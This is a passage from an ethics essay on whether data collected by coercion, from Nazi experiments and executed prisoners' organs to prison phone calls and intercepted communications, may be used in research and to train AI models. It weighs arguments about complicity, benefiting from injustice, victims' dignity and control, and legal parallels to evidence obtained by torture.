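Some of the agency's scientists also doubted the data itself, since Bickenbach had not recorded the prisoners' sex or weight, or how he measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, an executive at the consulting firm that used the data in the draft, replied that the prisoners' poor health was no drawback. He argued that the EPA had to protect the most vulnerable people living near the factories, and that data from weak prisoners would give a cautious estimate of the risk.

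Cohen thinks the decision was unfair to those residents. In The Scientist, Alan Nixon likewise argued that the data might save lives and accused his opponents of muddled thinking. But Cohen also admits that nobody knows whether the prisoners' results would have led to a different safe dose than the animal results did, so leaving them out may have done no harm.

### The Pernkopf atlas

Eduard Pernkopf, a Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna, produced an atlas of the human body that surgeons still admire for its detailed paintings. Some of the artists worked swastikas and SS lightning bolts into their signatures. In February 1939 the German education minister ordered that the bodies of executed prisoners go to the nearest anatomy department, and a later university investigation found that Pernkopf's institute had received at least 1,377 of them. Mages and Lohr (2017)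 note in *Body of evidence* that it is hard to establish which of these people appear in the atlas.

In 1997 the university sent libraries a one-page notice saying that the pictures might show victims of the regime and that each library could decide "whether and in what way" to use the atlas. Some doctors wanted to remove such work from medicine altogether. The anatomist Sabine Hildebrandt wanted publishers to keep printing the atlas with historical notes, so that it would teach ethics as well as anatomy. The librarians Mages and Lohr asked ten medical students after a seminar on the atlas's history, and all ten wanted it available with an explanation of its origin.

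The American Medical Association's 1998 report used the atlas as an example of tainted material that doctors could replace, because modern photographs and computer models were better for teaching. Some surgeons who operate on small nerves disagree. Susan Mackinnon, a surgeon in St Louis, consulted the atlas to treat a patient whose pain then stopped for the first time in years. In a 2019 survey of nerve surgeons by Andrew Yee and colleagues, 59% knew of the atlas and 13% were using it, so BBC Science Focus' *Forbidden medicine* may overstate its use when it says that lots of surgeons still use it.

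Mackinnon asked for guidance and received it in 2017 in the Vienna Protocol, a ruling in Jewish law by Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor. The ruling mainly covers what to do when someone discovers the remains of Nazi victims. Polak also allows surgeons to use the paintings to help patients, provided they tell everyone exactly what the paintings are.

### Transplants from executed prisoners

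The Chinese transplant papers differ from the German cases because the practice was recent and possibly continuing. For years Chinese hospitals transplanted organs from executed prisoners, as a senior health official acknowledged in 2005. A prisoner awaiting execution cannot freely refuse. In 2006 the Transplantation Society, the main international professional body, decided not to accept research based on such transplants at its meetings, but journals kept publishing studies from Chinese hospitals.

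In 2019 the Australian ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues published a review in *BMJ Open* of 445 studies of organ transplants in China, covering 85,477 transplants. In 412 of the studies the researchers did not say whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and in 439 they did not report that the donors had consented. Yet 324 reported approval from an ethics committee. Nineteen stated that no prisoners' organs were involved, although they described transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

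Rogers and colleagues called for journals to retract the papers pending an investigation. By August 2019 two journals, *PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation*, had retracted fifteen, about 3% of those reviewed. As with the DNA studies of Uyghurs and Tibetans, the editors acted because the researchers had not shown where the material came from or that anyone had agreed to give it. They did not weigh how useful the findings were to other patients. Publishing such research might also encourage hospitals to continue the practice, a practical reason for strictness that does not apply to Dachau.

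### The rules

In 1997 delegates to the American Medical Association asked for a policy forbidding the use of any material produced in violation of the Nuremberg Code. The association's ethics council declined to support a complete ban. It pointed out that much accepted medicine fails modern standards, including the anatomy that Vesalius published in 1543 after dissecting executed criminals, and that people disagree about what is unacceptable.

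In Opinion 7.2.2 of its current ethics code, the American Medical Association says that data from cruel and inhumane experiments should "virtually never be published", and that researchers must use ethically obtained data instead wherever it would serve the same purpose. It allows an exception only if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exists, and human lives "would certainly be lost" without it. Anyone who publishes the data must disclose that it comes from unethical research, describe what was wrong with the experiments, give compelling reasons for using it, and express respect for the victims.

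"Certainly" is a severe test. Rescuers can learn to use hot baths without the Dachau data. Hayward's survival suits come closer to meeting the test, but it would be hard to prove that anyone's life depended on Rascher's curve. For less cruel research, the 1998 report required only that the data be the sole data of its kind and necessary for advancing knowledge and saving lives. Most coerced training data would probably belong in that group, but a company that wanted prisoners' calls in order to sell better transcription software would struggle to meet even this lower standard.

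Kirkwood, in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, thinks Opinion 7.2.2 is too weak and would also ask who collected the data, who gains from it, and how much it adds to what is already available. For example, Jewish doctors in the Warsaw Ghetto, who were themselves starving, recorded the course of starvation in the people around them. Kirkwood treats their records more leniently than an oppressor's because the doctors had not caused the hunger. Kirkwood would also ensure that the perpetrators' families do not profit. This concern is stronger for a firm like Securus, which recorded the calls itself and sells the product.

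Under a proposal published in 2024, the people who want the data would no longer decide whether it can be used. A new institute under UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, would keep a registry of unethical research whose results still have scientific value. Anyone wishing to use an entry would apply through a local ethics committee to a board of ethicists, doctors, scientists and victims' representatives. Citations would carry a mark showing the data's origin and omit the original researchers' names to deny them credit.

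The board would also require a minimum expected benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as one, and a year at half that quality counts as half. A treatment that gave 100 patients two more years in full health each would score 200. The proposal sets no figure for the threshold and is meant as a preliminary framework for others to refine.

Giving victims' representatives a say is a larger change than the arithmetic. Under Opinion 7.2.2, doctors should respect victims, but victims have no part in the decision. Leaving them out is easier to defend when almost all of them are dead. Many of the prisoners and Palestinians whose calls were used to train language models are alive and could be consulted.

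### Where use was tolerated

People who accepted the use of such material, knowing where it came from, gave similar reasons. Hayward and Mackinnon both had a grave need, believed nothing else would serve as well, and were open about what they were using. According to The Irish Times' *Is it acceptable to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, Gillam would not rule out publishing Nazi data, provided scientists say where it came from, describe the suffering involved and condemn the research. These conditions are close to Polak's.

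The refusals mostly fit the same pattern. Thomas believed that the EPA had substitutes for the phosgene data, and the transplant researchers had not established the origin of the organs they studied. Pozos is the exception, because he came to reject data he considered accurate, useful and partly irreplaceable.

For decades, papers cited the Dachau results without saying how they were obtained. These citations do not fit the pattern either. Many of the scientists who read those papers could not tell from the reference that prisoners had died in the experiments, so they never had the chance to weigh the need for the data or look for a substitute.

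## Whether using the data shares in the wrong or wrongs the victims again

People who refuse to use coercively collected data such as the Dachau data, whatever its benefits, usually hold that using it makes them complicit in the crime, that nobody should profit from an injustice, or that it wrongs the victims again. Philosophers developed these arguments for medical records, human tissue and money, and a trained model differs from all of those.

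### Complicity

Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. The simplest version of the complicity argument is that collecting the data was a serious wrong, and anyone who knowingly uses the data associates with that wrong and so shares in it. The ethicist Ronald Green has described the feeling that "just to pick up" a book with pictures of people the Nazis murdered makes the reader an accessory.

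But nothing done today can cause a past wrong. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices must make a difference to the wrong through the person who commits it. On this view, someone who draws a robber a floor plan of the bank is an accomplice. Hayward, who used Rascher's cooling curve to test survival suits, is not, because the prisoners had died decades earlier. Tuvel (2015), in *Against the Use of Knowledge Gained from Animal Experimentation*, describes a related objection by the philosopher Dennis Plaisted. If using the product of a crime made people complicit in it, surgeons who transplant a murder victim's organs would be complicit in the murder.

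One reply, from James Burtchaell, is that people who associate with an evil gradually lose the ability to condemn it. This can happen, since a company whose best product depends on prisoners' calls has a strong motive to stop asking whether anyone should have recorded them. But it isn't inevitable, as Hayward used the Dachau data and still disliked doing so. When it does happen, it harms the character of whoever uses the data, which seems minor next to what happened to the prisoners.

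Catholic moral theology has a finer scale. Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, while material cooperation means helping without sharing it. The more remote the material cooperation, the weaker the reason needed to justify it. In 2020 the Vatican applied this scale to Covid-19 vaccines whose makers had used cells descended from an aborted foetus. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* (Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Vatican told Catholics that taking such a vaccine was not formal cooperation with the abortion, and that they could take it if they could not get a less troubling one. Many objectors minded Pfizer's vaccine less because the company had used the cells only for testing.

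On the same scale, an engineer who picks prison calls for a training set is close to the wrong, while a patient whose doctor dictates notes to the finished model is far from it. A company that submits finished software to NIST's tests on mugshots is in something like Pfizer's position. But the scale measures only how close someone is to a wrong, not whether they contributed to it. Giubilini and colleagues, who accept for the sake of argument that abortion is wrong, object that a causal link to a past wrong does not make present use wrong. This objection seems right for a crime that is completely over.

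Silence, however, might make someone complicit. Thomas Aquinas listed nine ways of sharing in another person's wrong, including failing to denounce it. Donohue (2024), in *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, gives the example of an academic who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and does not report it. The academic may have neither caused nor intended the harassment, but Donohue argues that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation and can become complicit by failing in them.

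Although silence about a finished crime comes too late to affect the criminal's decisions, it can affect the decisions of later users. A developer who leaves the prison calls out of a model's documentation prevents customers from considering them when deciding whether to use the model. The developer can easily avoid this wrong by disclosing the source, so it is a reason for openness but not much of a reason against training.

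The case for complicity is much stronger while the collection continues. Julius Hallervorden, a brain researcher in Berlin, started a collaboration with the killers in the Nazis' "euthanasia" programme, which murdered psychiatric patients and disabled children, and accepted the brains of hundreds of its victims. *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization* (Czech, Weindling and Druml, 2021) quotes him as saying afterwards, "It really wasn't my concern where they came from". Even if nobody died because of his interest, he gave the killers a reason to remove and preserve the brains. Someone who reads his papers today gives them no such reason, because the collection has ended.

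A developer contributes to an ongoing collection programme by paying a prison telephone contractor for recordings or helping a police laboratory label faces, but not by copying a leaked archive without paying or telling anyone. Many buyers are an intermediate case, because the contractor would keep recording without their money. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* argues that a single purchase of this kind may make the buyer only slightly complicit, and that other reasons may outweigh the reasons against it.

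Complicity therefore depends less on a model's history than on how much the model helps people who are still collecting data by coercion. If an army trains a model on old intercepts and uses it to search new ones, the model makes the new intercepts more valuable, and anyone who helps build it contributes to the surveillance. If a hospital uses the same model and no money or improvements go back to the army, that use does not contribute to the surveillance.

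### Profiting from an injustice

Gardner allows that profiting from someone else's crime after the fact may be a separate wrong. For example, a foreign company might earn more in a country because slaves built the roads there. The company did not enslave anyone, but many people think it should not simply keep the extra profit.

Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* retells a story that the philosopher Daniel Butt uses to support this intuition. Four farmers share an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One of them secretly diverts an underground river to enlarge her own harvest, but she makes a mistake that ruins her crop and one neighbour's, and doubles another neighbour's from 200 kilos to 400. She then kills herself. The neighbour whose crop was ruined will die without 200 kilos. The fourth farmer has 700 through hard work, so she could spare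 the food more easily. Butt thinks that the farmer whose crop doubled should provide it, because her surplus comes from the wrongdoing.

This principle is about compensation, so it gives little guidance when nobody can reach the victims. Unterreiner imagines a dictatorship that uses forced labour and lets no foreigner contact the labourers. In that case, the principle gives a foreign customer no clear reason to give up the savings from cheap goods. A company that trained on DNA from Tibetan villagers could be in the same position, since it may have neither the villagers' names nor a safe way to send them money.

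Tom Parr argues that a benefit is morally tainted if the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it. Giving it up frustrates the wrongdoer's plan, which keeping it would complete. On his view, the proceeds need not go to the victims of that particular wrong. Suppose an embezzler robs two people equally, gives you the first one's money and spends the second one's on wine. Parr thinks it would be unfair for you to repay only the first. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, replies that you may still have an extra reason to help the person whose loss became your gain, partly because this can be a weak form of restitution.

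Parr makes an exception for waste, holding that no one has a duty to give up a benefit if the only way to do so is to destroy it.

His account fits Securus, which recorded the calls and meant to gain from them. It fits an outsider badly, because police do not intend a foreign start-up to profit from their leaked files. Unterreiner describes a similar case, in which a retired mob boss leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter, but his lawyer steals the money for himself. The lawyer has thwarted the boss's plan, yet he seems no more entitled to the money than the granddaughter was.

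Unterreiner's "use theory" is that benefiting from an injustice is wrong when people accept the benefit voluntarily and mainly intend to use the injustice for their own gain. The theory also explains why an anti-smoking campaigner may keep a salary that depends on tobacco deaths. By this test, a start-up that trains a commercial product on leaked police recordings acts wrongly, while a human rights group that trains the same model to look for missing detainees probably does not.

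Motives, however, are mixed and easy to misstate. Unterreiner admits not knowing what to say if the lawyer had used the money to start a business that gave people good jobs, and most AI companies would describe themselves similarly. Their prices and whom they allow to use the model are better evidence of their intentions than their mission statements.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that innocent people have any duty not to benefit from injustice. As Aarhus University summarises his argument, the four best explanations of the duty have implausible implications. One explanation is that people who keep the proceeds of an injustice undermine their own condemnation of it. But then a victim who turned down repayment would also undermine the condemnation, and so would implausibly have a duty to accept the money.

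This is a good argument, but it covers only innocent beneficiaries, who could not have prevented the injustice and did not choose to gain from it. A clinic that bought a model without being told about the prison calls is innocent in this sense, but an engineer who knowingly selected the calls is not. Avia Pasternak, whose view Unterreiner also discusses, holds that people who choose to benefit can owe the victims more than they gained. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that innocent beneficiaries may have duties on other grounds, such as being better off than the victims.

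Suppose a developer does have to give up the benefit of coerced recordings. Unlike the lawyer, who could hand over the cars, the developer cannot hand over the part of the model that came from the recordings, because training on them changed the same weights as every other example did. Deleting the whole model would also destroy what it learned from properly collected data, so Parr's exception for waste might seem to let the developer keep everything.

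A developer can measure the benefit it gets from coercively collected data and pay it out in money. Suppose a speech model trained partly on prisoners' calls gets 10% of words wrong, and a model trained the same way without the calls gets 12% wrong. If the first would earn $5 million a year and the second $4 million, the calls are worth $1 million a year. The comparison requires another training run, which is expensive for a large model, but a pair of smaller models would give an estimate.

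The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit. Suppose the company could have paid volunteers $300,000 to record similar conversations and reached 10% that way. Duus-Otterström distinguishes two measures of benefit. The usual one compares how people fared with how they would otherwise have fared, so the company would owe only the $300,000 it saved. The other counts any good they received that the injustice produced, so the company would still owe the $1 million a year. The second seems fairer here, since a company should not owe less because it ignored a decent option.

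Besides paying money, a developer could give up the benefit by letting the people whose speech it used have the model for free, or by running it for purposes they choose. Either would avoid Parr's problem of waste, but both raise the question of what those people want.

### Disrespect and control

The third argument comes from survivors of the Nazi experiments. Quinn (2018), in *Dignity, justice, and the Nazi data debate*, reconstructs their objections to using the results. In this view, the survivors are the "living data", so anyone who uses the data uses them, again without asking them. Using the data therefore violates their dignity now, whatever good comes of it.

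Quinn's argument depends on an unusual idea of dignity, which ties it to control over one's own life. The experiments almost completely destroyed that control. On this view, victims can regain some of it by deciding what happens to the data, and relatives or other representatives can do this for the dead. The argument would fail if dignity belonged to every human being unconditionally, as Kant held, because then neither the experimenters nor later scientists could take it away or damage it.

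This view implies that a prisoner has less dignity than a guard, which most people who defend prisoners would deny. But the case for control doesn't depend on this view. If someone took your private conversations by force, a stranger who later decides what to do with them without consulting you repeats part of the wrong, however much dignity you have.

Some philosophers think that using the data is not in itself disrespectful. Tuvel discusses an example by Ridley in which a murder leads the police to improve security in the area. The neighbours are safer as a result, and nobody would say that their safety insults the victim. People can benefit from a wrong and still respect those who suffered it.

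Tuvel replies that whether the use is disrespectful depends on who benefits. Suppose the victim was a black man killed in a white neighbourhood for racist reasons, and the police then improved security only for the white residents. That would be disrespectful, because it expresses the same low regard for black people that led to the killing. The reply applies well to models. An army that trains a model on Palestinians' calls and uses it to choose which Palestinians to arrest treats them as material both in the training and in the arrests. Using the same recordings to build an emergency line that understands Palestinian dialect would serve the callers' own community. Tuvel's argument counts much less against the emergency line, but Quinn's still applies unless the callers or their representatives have agreed.

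Both Plaisted and Gillam point out that people accept organs from murder victims. One reader, a relative of a victim of the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele, replied to Gillam that organ donors choose before they die, or their families choose for them, while the victims of the experiments had no choice. The organ example therefore supports using coerced data only where someone entitled to decide has agreed.

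In Gillam's own view, society owes victims recognition that they were wronged, an effort to punish those responsible, compensation, and a refusal to forget or whitewash what happened. If society has broadly met these obligations to the victims of the Nazi experiments, through the Nuremberg trials and the lasting condemnation since, using the data openly may be permissible. This condition is harder to meet in the current cases than for Dachau. No court has tried anyone for taking the DNA of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and the Israeli army and Securus both defend what they do.

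Openness is also harder with a model. A journal can print a note about the prisoners beside Rascher's cooling curve, but a model's answer draws on all its training at once, so there is no particular sentence to attach the note to. The developer can describe the source in the documentation, but people who use the model through another company's app may never read it.

The more a model retains about the people in its training set, the more running it still "uses" them. Czech and colleagues think that research on a victim's tissue can do more posthumous harm than research on abstract data. Weights are usually even more abstract than such data. A model probably keeps almost nothing of an average phone call, so it is a stretch to say that each answer uses the caller again. The disrespect mostly occurs earlier, when the developer decides to train without asking. Models that memorise rare details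 are exceptions, as are some face recognition models, from which researchers have recovered some of the training photographs. The people in those photographs can be exposed again for as long as the model exists.

Czech and colleagues add that unquestioned use of victims' remains, and of data derived from them, harms society as well as the victims. This concern applies even if a model retains nothing about anyone, though it is hard to say how much weight it should have.

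### Who may speak for the victims

According to a review of Quinn's book, *Dignity, Justice, and the Nazi Data Debate* (2020), guidelines on such data have almost never included the voices of victims and survivors. Including them requires knowing who they are, but decades after the war researchers had still identified only clusters of victims, according to *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*.

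German institutions responded in two ways to a scandal over their anatomical collections around 1990. The University of Tübingen investigated the origin of each specimen and published its findings. The Max Planck Society, which had inherited Hallervorden's collection, buried its doubtful specimens together in Munich without thorough documentation. This made it harder to identify the dead and consult their families, even though the burial looked respectful.

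Even people acting on the victims' behalf can disagree. The historian Götz Aly traced some of Hallervorden's brain sections to 33 children killed on one day in October 1940 and wanted the sections destroyed out of respect. The anatomist Jürgen Winckler wanted such specimens kept as a memorial and a warning to scientists. Survivors and relatives at the Minnesota conference on the Dachau data were also divided.

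Identifying the people in recordings can intrude on them further. To find out who is speaking in an archive of intercepted calls, someone has to listen to the calls or run voice recognition on them. A developer who wanted to ask the speakers' permission might therefore have to repeat the surveillance first. It would be better to announce publicly what the archive contains and let people come forward, although coming forward may be dangerous in an occupied territory or a police state.

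People in detention can be identified, but their consent is hard to trust. If Securus asked prisoners to approve training on their calls, many might agree because they feared losing access to the phone. Former prisoners can answer more freely, and so can the relatives recorded on the calls. For Uyghurs, exile organisations such as the Uyghur Human Rights Project can speak openly, but the people still in Xinjiang did not elect them and cannot safely contradict them.

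For these reasons, a representative's refusal should count for more than a representative's permission. If an exile group refuses when most of the victims would have agreed, the developer has to find other data and the victims may miss out on a useful model, but if the group agrees when most would have refused, someone has again used the victims against their will. The same reasoning suggests that when nobody can speak for the victims, developers should by default not train on the data. That default would be too strict for centuries-old data, but it suits recordings of people who are still alive.

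### Whether taint passes down the chain

Developers usually use a dataset more than once. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, examined ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that helped start the modern boom in AI. They found that none of its pictures of people came with consent, and that some were covert photographs taken up women's skirts or on beaches. They compare models trained on such a dataset to jewellery made with blood diamonds, which armed groups sell to fund wars. In their view, the moral problem affects every later application, even seemingly harmless ones such as software for making art.

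The comparison with blood diamonds is right that customers cannot see where the product came from and that ignorance is convenient for the seller. But the main objection to blood diamonds is that buying them funds more killing, whereas copying a dataset often pays the collector nothing. A diamond also remains the same stone when it is set in a ring, while training mixes each photograph with millions of others and the model retains little of most of them. If taint passed on at full strength, it would spread to nearly everything, because models' outputs end up on the web, where other developers collect them for training. Developers would soon have no cleaner option to choose. Plaisted's objection that complicity condemns too many things also applies to this view of taint.

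The three arguments weaken at different points in the following example. Suppose police in a repressive state record a minority's phone calls and a laboratory turns them into a dataset. A company trains a speech model on that dataset and other data. A second company distils the model into a smaller one, which a hospital uses to transcribe patients' appointments.

All the arguments are strongest against the dataset, because it consists entirely of coerced recordings, anyone who opens it can hear the callers, and paying for it may support further recording.

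Most of the individual calls have left almost no trace in the first company's model, so the claim that the callers are being used again is weaker. But the benefit remains, because those calls made the model able to process the minority's speech. The company also chose the dataset, so it cannot claim innocence unless the laboratory misled it.

The ethics of the next step depend on how the second company builds its model. Fine-tuning the first model may preserve whatever it had memorised. Distillation passes on the first model's skill but perhaps very little of what it memorised (studies disagree on how much), so it can remove most of the privacy complaint but almost none of the complaint about profit. A company that distilled the model to keep the skill and get rid of the evidence is more to blame than one that chose it as a teacher because it performed well.

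The hospital is the hardest case. If nobody told it about the recordings, it is an innocent beneficiary, and Lippert-Rasmussen's argument gives some reason to think it owes the callers nothing for having benefited. Once it finds out, it has to choose whether to continue benefiting. Tuvel considers a similar problem in gynaecology. Much of the field goes back to J. Marion Sims, who performed his first successful fistula operation in 1849 after operating on enslaved women without consent or anaesthetic. Tuvel thinks there is a real moral reason not to use what he learned, but that withdrawing it would do more harm, so doctors should use it, teach its history and work against racism in medicine.

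A model is easier to replace than a whole field of medicine such as gynaecology. The first company could train a new model without the calls, and the hospital could switch to another supplier, perhaps with somewhat worse transcripts. The excuse that it is too late is therefore weaker for a model, especially a new one that few other products depend on.

Being further removed from the recordings does not protect the hospital from complicity either. If part of its licence fee goes back to the police, who are still recording, the hospital is helping to fund the surveillance. A researcher who downloaded a free copy of the dataset years earlier may be much closer to the recordings and yet contribute nothing to the surveillance.

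## Whether benefits can justify use, and whether use invites more coercion

Someone can accept that using coercively collected data is always somewhat wrong and still think the benefits outweigh the wrong. The police have already drawn the blood or recorded the calls, and deleting the files will not undo that. Refusing to train on the files helps none of the victims, while a model trained on them might save lives.

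Lowther's *Can Science Ethically Make Use Of Data*, a runner-up essay for an Oxford practical ethics prize, sets out a stronger version of this argument. If ignoring the data delays a treatment, people suffer needlessly, so a scientist who ignores it also does something wrong. Tuvel's *Against the Use of Knowledge Gained from Animal Experimentation* rejects this conclusion but describes another reason for it, that refusing the knowledge would further insult the animals killed to obtain it. People make much the same argument about human victims.

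The argument that benefits can justify use is strongest in a case like this. An earthquake hits a region whose people speak a dialect that no commercial speech software understands, and callers overwhelm the emergency line. The only large collection of the dialect is an archive of phone calls tapped by the secret police of a government that fell years ago. A relief agency could use it to train a transcription model within days. It would be hard to tell the agency to leave the archive alone out of respect for the people on the tapes, when some of them may now need rescue.

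Few real cases are as favourable as the earthquake example. The argument assumes that the data adds something no other data would, and that using it does no new harm. In the example, the first assumption is true by stipulation and the second is nearly true.

### What the data adds

Lowther thinks the argument from benefit cannot settle whether to use tainted data, because nobody can know in advance whether using it will do more good than harm. When the data is a training set, a developer can at least measure much of the good.

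Suppose the relief agency tests how often a model correctly transcribes the caller's address. (These numbers are illustrative.) A model trained on the speech data already available gets 70% right. Adding 1,000 hours of tapped calls raises this to 88%, while adding 1,000 hours recorded by paid, consenting volunteers raises it to 86%. If the agency could have hired the volunteers, the archive's marginal contribution, meaning what it adds over the best available alternative, is 2 points, not the 18 points a defender of using the archive might claim by comparing 88% with 70%.

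Two percentage points can still matter. On a line that takes 10,000 calls a year, they mean 200 more correct addresses. If the volunteers need a year to make their recordings, the agency's choice for that year is between getting 88% and 70% of addresses right, a difference of 1,800 addresses. The argument from benefit might then justify using the archive for a year and retiring the model once the volunteers' version is ready. People who defend the use of tainted data seldom propose an end date, but in many cases their argument supports only temporary use.

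The comparison is unfair if the test calls also come from the secret police's tapes, because the model trained on those tapes has already learned from the same microphones and the same kinds of conversation. It is also unreliable if the test is small. On 100 test calls, a gap of two percentage points is a difference of two calls, which could easily be luck.

Another problem is that a developer has to train on the coerced data to measure what it adds. The developer can avoid this by training on 250, 500 and then 1,000 hours of volunteers' speech and checking whether accuracy is still improving. If it has nearly levelled off, another 1,000 hours from any source will probably add little. In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) similarly think that even a whole country's patient records may bring diminishing returns for medical AI.

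Lowther tries to resolve the stalemate by arguing that science depends on replication, and that because nobody can ethically repeat an unethical experiment, its data is inadmissible whatever good it might do. This seems too strict even for science, since astronomers cannot rerun a supernova. The argument applies even less to models. The relief agency can test the finished model on new calls from people who agreed to take part, so it doesn't have to trust the archive as evidence.

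Some coerced data is hard to replace. A dialect that people speak but rarely write may be almost absent from the web, which is why Unit 8200 found its intercepts so useful. But a developer could pay speakers to record themselves. If they decline because of what the model is for, the developer lacks the data because they refused to provide it, not because it is scarce. The shortage is more serious when the last fluent speakers have died or there is no time to make recordings.

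Data from volunteers can also differ from what people produce in ordinary life. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, describe researchers who worried that passwords invented for a study would be worse data than the ones people actually use, but who were also wary of benefiting from stolen password files. Similarly, people who know a researcher is listening may talk more carefully than they do to a sister. For images of child sexual abuse, no consented version of the data can exist.

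The collector may also have caused the shortage of other data. A government that keeps independent linguists out of a region and taps every phone there will end up with the only large archive of the local speech. If being irreplaceable were enough to justify using data, the government could make its archive more acceptable by shutting everyone else out more thoroughly. Developers who want such recordings should at least try recording exiles first.

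### What new harm the use does

A model can expose the people whose data it learned from. A large model retains almost nothing of the average phone call, but it might retain a rare surname that appeared beside an address. The consequences of a leak also depend on who is exposed. Being identified may embarrass someone who wrote a restaurant review, but it could send someone who spoke to a foreign journalist to prison. Developers can use software to remove names and numbers before training, though it will miss some.

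Photographs carry similar risks. Human Rights Watch (2024) found private pictures of Australian children in LAION-5B, a large dataset that developers have used to train image models. One was a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video that its owner had kept out of search results. The children had no chance to refuse, though the collectors did not coerce anyone the way a prison does. Biometric Update's *Photos of Australian children found in AI training dataset, create deepfake risk* warns of leaks of private information and the use of the children's images in pornographic fakes.

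AI-generated fakes of a child are harder to blame on that child's photograph being in the training set. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from schools' websites and social media. Much of the content was AI-generated. Someone who has a child's photograph can give it directly to an image model, whether or not the model trained on it. To produce a fake, the model needs a general ability to draw convincing children, which it learns from other children's pictures.

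Speech models can harm people outside the training set in the same way. A model that learned a dialect from ten thousand tapped callers can transcribe the calls of everyone else who speaks it. Removing names from the tapes would not help those people, because the harm comes from the model's ability to transcribe their dialect, not from anything it memorized. This is the main new harm when an army trains a model on the calls of a population it controls, or when Securus trains one on prisoners' calls to monitor prisoners.

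The earthquake model has this problem too. The relief agency means well, but the next government might want to tap phones again, and the agency would have built the software that government needs. If the agency publishes the weights, it can't take them back. It should therefore disclose where the training data came from but keep control of the model.

### Whether use rewards the collector

Using coerced data can also cause harm indirectly, by giving people a reason to collect more of it. Lowther points out that if scientists use tainted data, later researchers who collect such data can be sure it will be used, even if they are censured. Punishing the collector while keeping the data therefore removes only part of the reward.

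The incentive is obvious when a developer pays for recordings, and less obvious when the collector has other reasons to record, as police and prisons do. Demand for training data can still change what those collectors do. Suppose a prison phone company records every call and deletes the recordings after a year. If AI developers offered $2 million for each year's recordings, the company would not record more calls, but it would have a reason to keep the recordings for ten years and to lobby against giving families a private line.

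Using the data can also help its collector politically. Tuvel argues that animal experiments continue partly because people can defend them by pointing to useful results, and that this defence fails if nobody may use the results. Similarly, if a popular medical app is built on a police DNA database, the police have a new argument for keeping the database. Kirkwood worries about institutions that apologise for a wrong while keeping the advantages it gave them, and expects private ownership and patents to make the problem worse.

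These considerations hardly apply to a collector that no longer exists. Training on the fallen secret police's archive rewards nobody who tapped a phone, and a secret policeman still serving elsewhere has little to gain from knowing that relief workers may use his tapes after his own government falls. A company is different because it expects to still exist and benefit from the data it collects. If regulators let one firm keep a model trained on data it took by coercion, other firms will notice that they might be able to do the same.

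Leaked data falls between these cases. Copying a leaked police file does little to encourage the police to coerce more people. But if developers regularly buy such files from hackers, they encourage theft, and the people in the files suffer a second intrusion.

### What the law does with evidence from torture

The closest legal rule concerns statements made under torture. Article 15 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) requires states to ensure that such a statement "shall not be invoked as evidence in any proceedings". The only exception is that a court may hear the statement in a case against someone accused of torture, as evidence that the victim made it.

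Burgers and Danelius, who wrote a standard commentary on the convention, gave two reasons for the rule. The first is that people under torture will say anything, so their statements are often unreliable. Like the "bad science" objection to the Dachau results, this reason has little force for most training data. The second is the incentive argument that torturers lose an important reason for torturing if courts refuse the statements.

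International Crimes Database's *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department (No. 2)* summarises the leading British case. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided it in December 2005. Ten men had appealed to a special tribunal after the Home Secretary certified them as suspected terrorists. The government wanted the tribunal to be able to consider statements that foreign officials might have obtained by torture, as long as no British official had taken part. It argued that foreign agencies might stop sharing intelligence if Britain asked too many questions about how they got it.

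The judges ruled that the tribunal could not hear such evidence. Lord Bingham called it "unreliable, unfair, offensive to ordinary standards of humanity and decency", but he accepted that the Home Secretary could lawfully rely on it when deciding to arrest or search someone. Lord Nicholls wrote that if a tortured prisoner reveals where a bomb is, it would be "ludicrous" for the police to disregard the information. He thought police action was different from a trial because it is often urgent and usually affects a person's liberty only briefly.

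Deterrence alone does not explain this compromise. A foreign interrogator looking for a bomb or a dissident loses little if a London tribunal refuses to read the transcript. If removing the reward for torture were the only aim, the police would have to ignore the transcript too. The judges were also protecting the courts, which they thought would disgrace themselves by using evidence obtained by torture to decide someone's fate.

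Applied to models, the compromise would allow the earthquake line, where the need is urgent and the use can end when the emergency does. It supports a commercial product that runs for years much less, and it weighs most heavily against using coerced data in models that help decide asylum claims or prison sentences. Suppose a police force trained a model on confessions, some of them made under torture, and a court then used the model's score to assess a defendant. The statements made under torture would have influenced the result without appearing in the court file.

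The rule does not directly govern training, and most coerced data comes from coercion less severe than torture. Lord Bingham declined to extend the rule automatically to evidence from inhuman or degrading treatment. The comparison helps us reason about the problem, but it does not settle whether anyone may train on prison calls.

The judges also disagreed about proof, and developers face the same difficulty. The majority held that the tribunal should exclude a statement only if it was more likely than not that it was obtained by torture. Lord Bingham thought nobody could ever meet that test, because "the foreign torturer does not boast of his trade." He proposed that a suspect should only have to give a plausible reason for concern, such as the statement coming from a country known for torture. The tribunal would then investigate and exclude the statement unless it could rule out a real risk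 of torture.

His example of what goes wrong otherwise was a terrorism trial in Hamburg, where the US government supplied summaries of statements by three men but would not say how it had questioned them. The judges inferred from the contents of the summaries that nobody had used torture. A developer who looks through a dataset of DNA profiles or transcripts, sees nothing alarming and concludes that nobody was coerced is making the same kind of inference from even less evidence.

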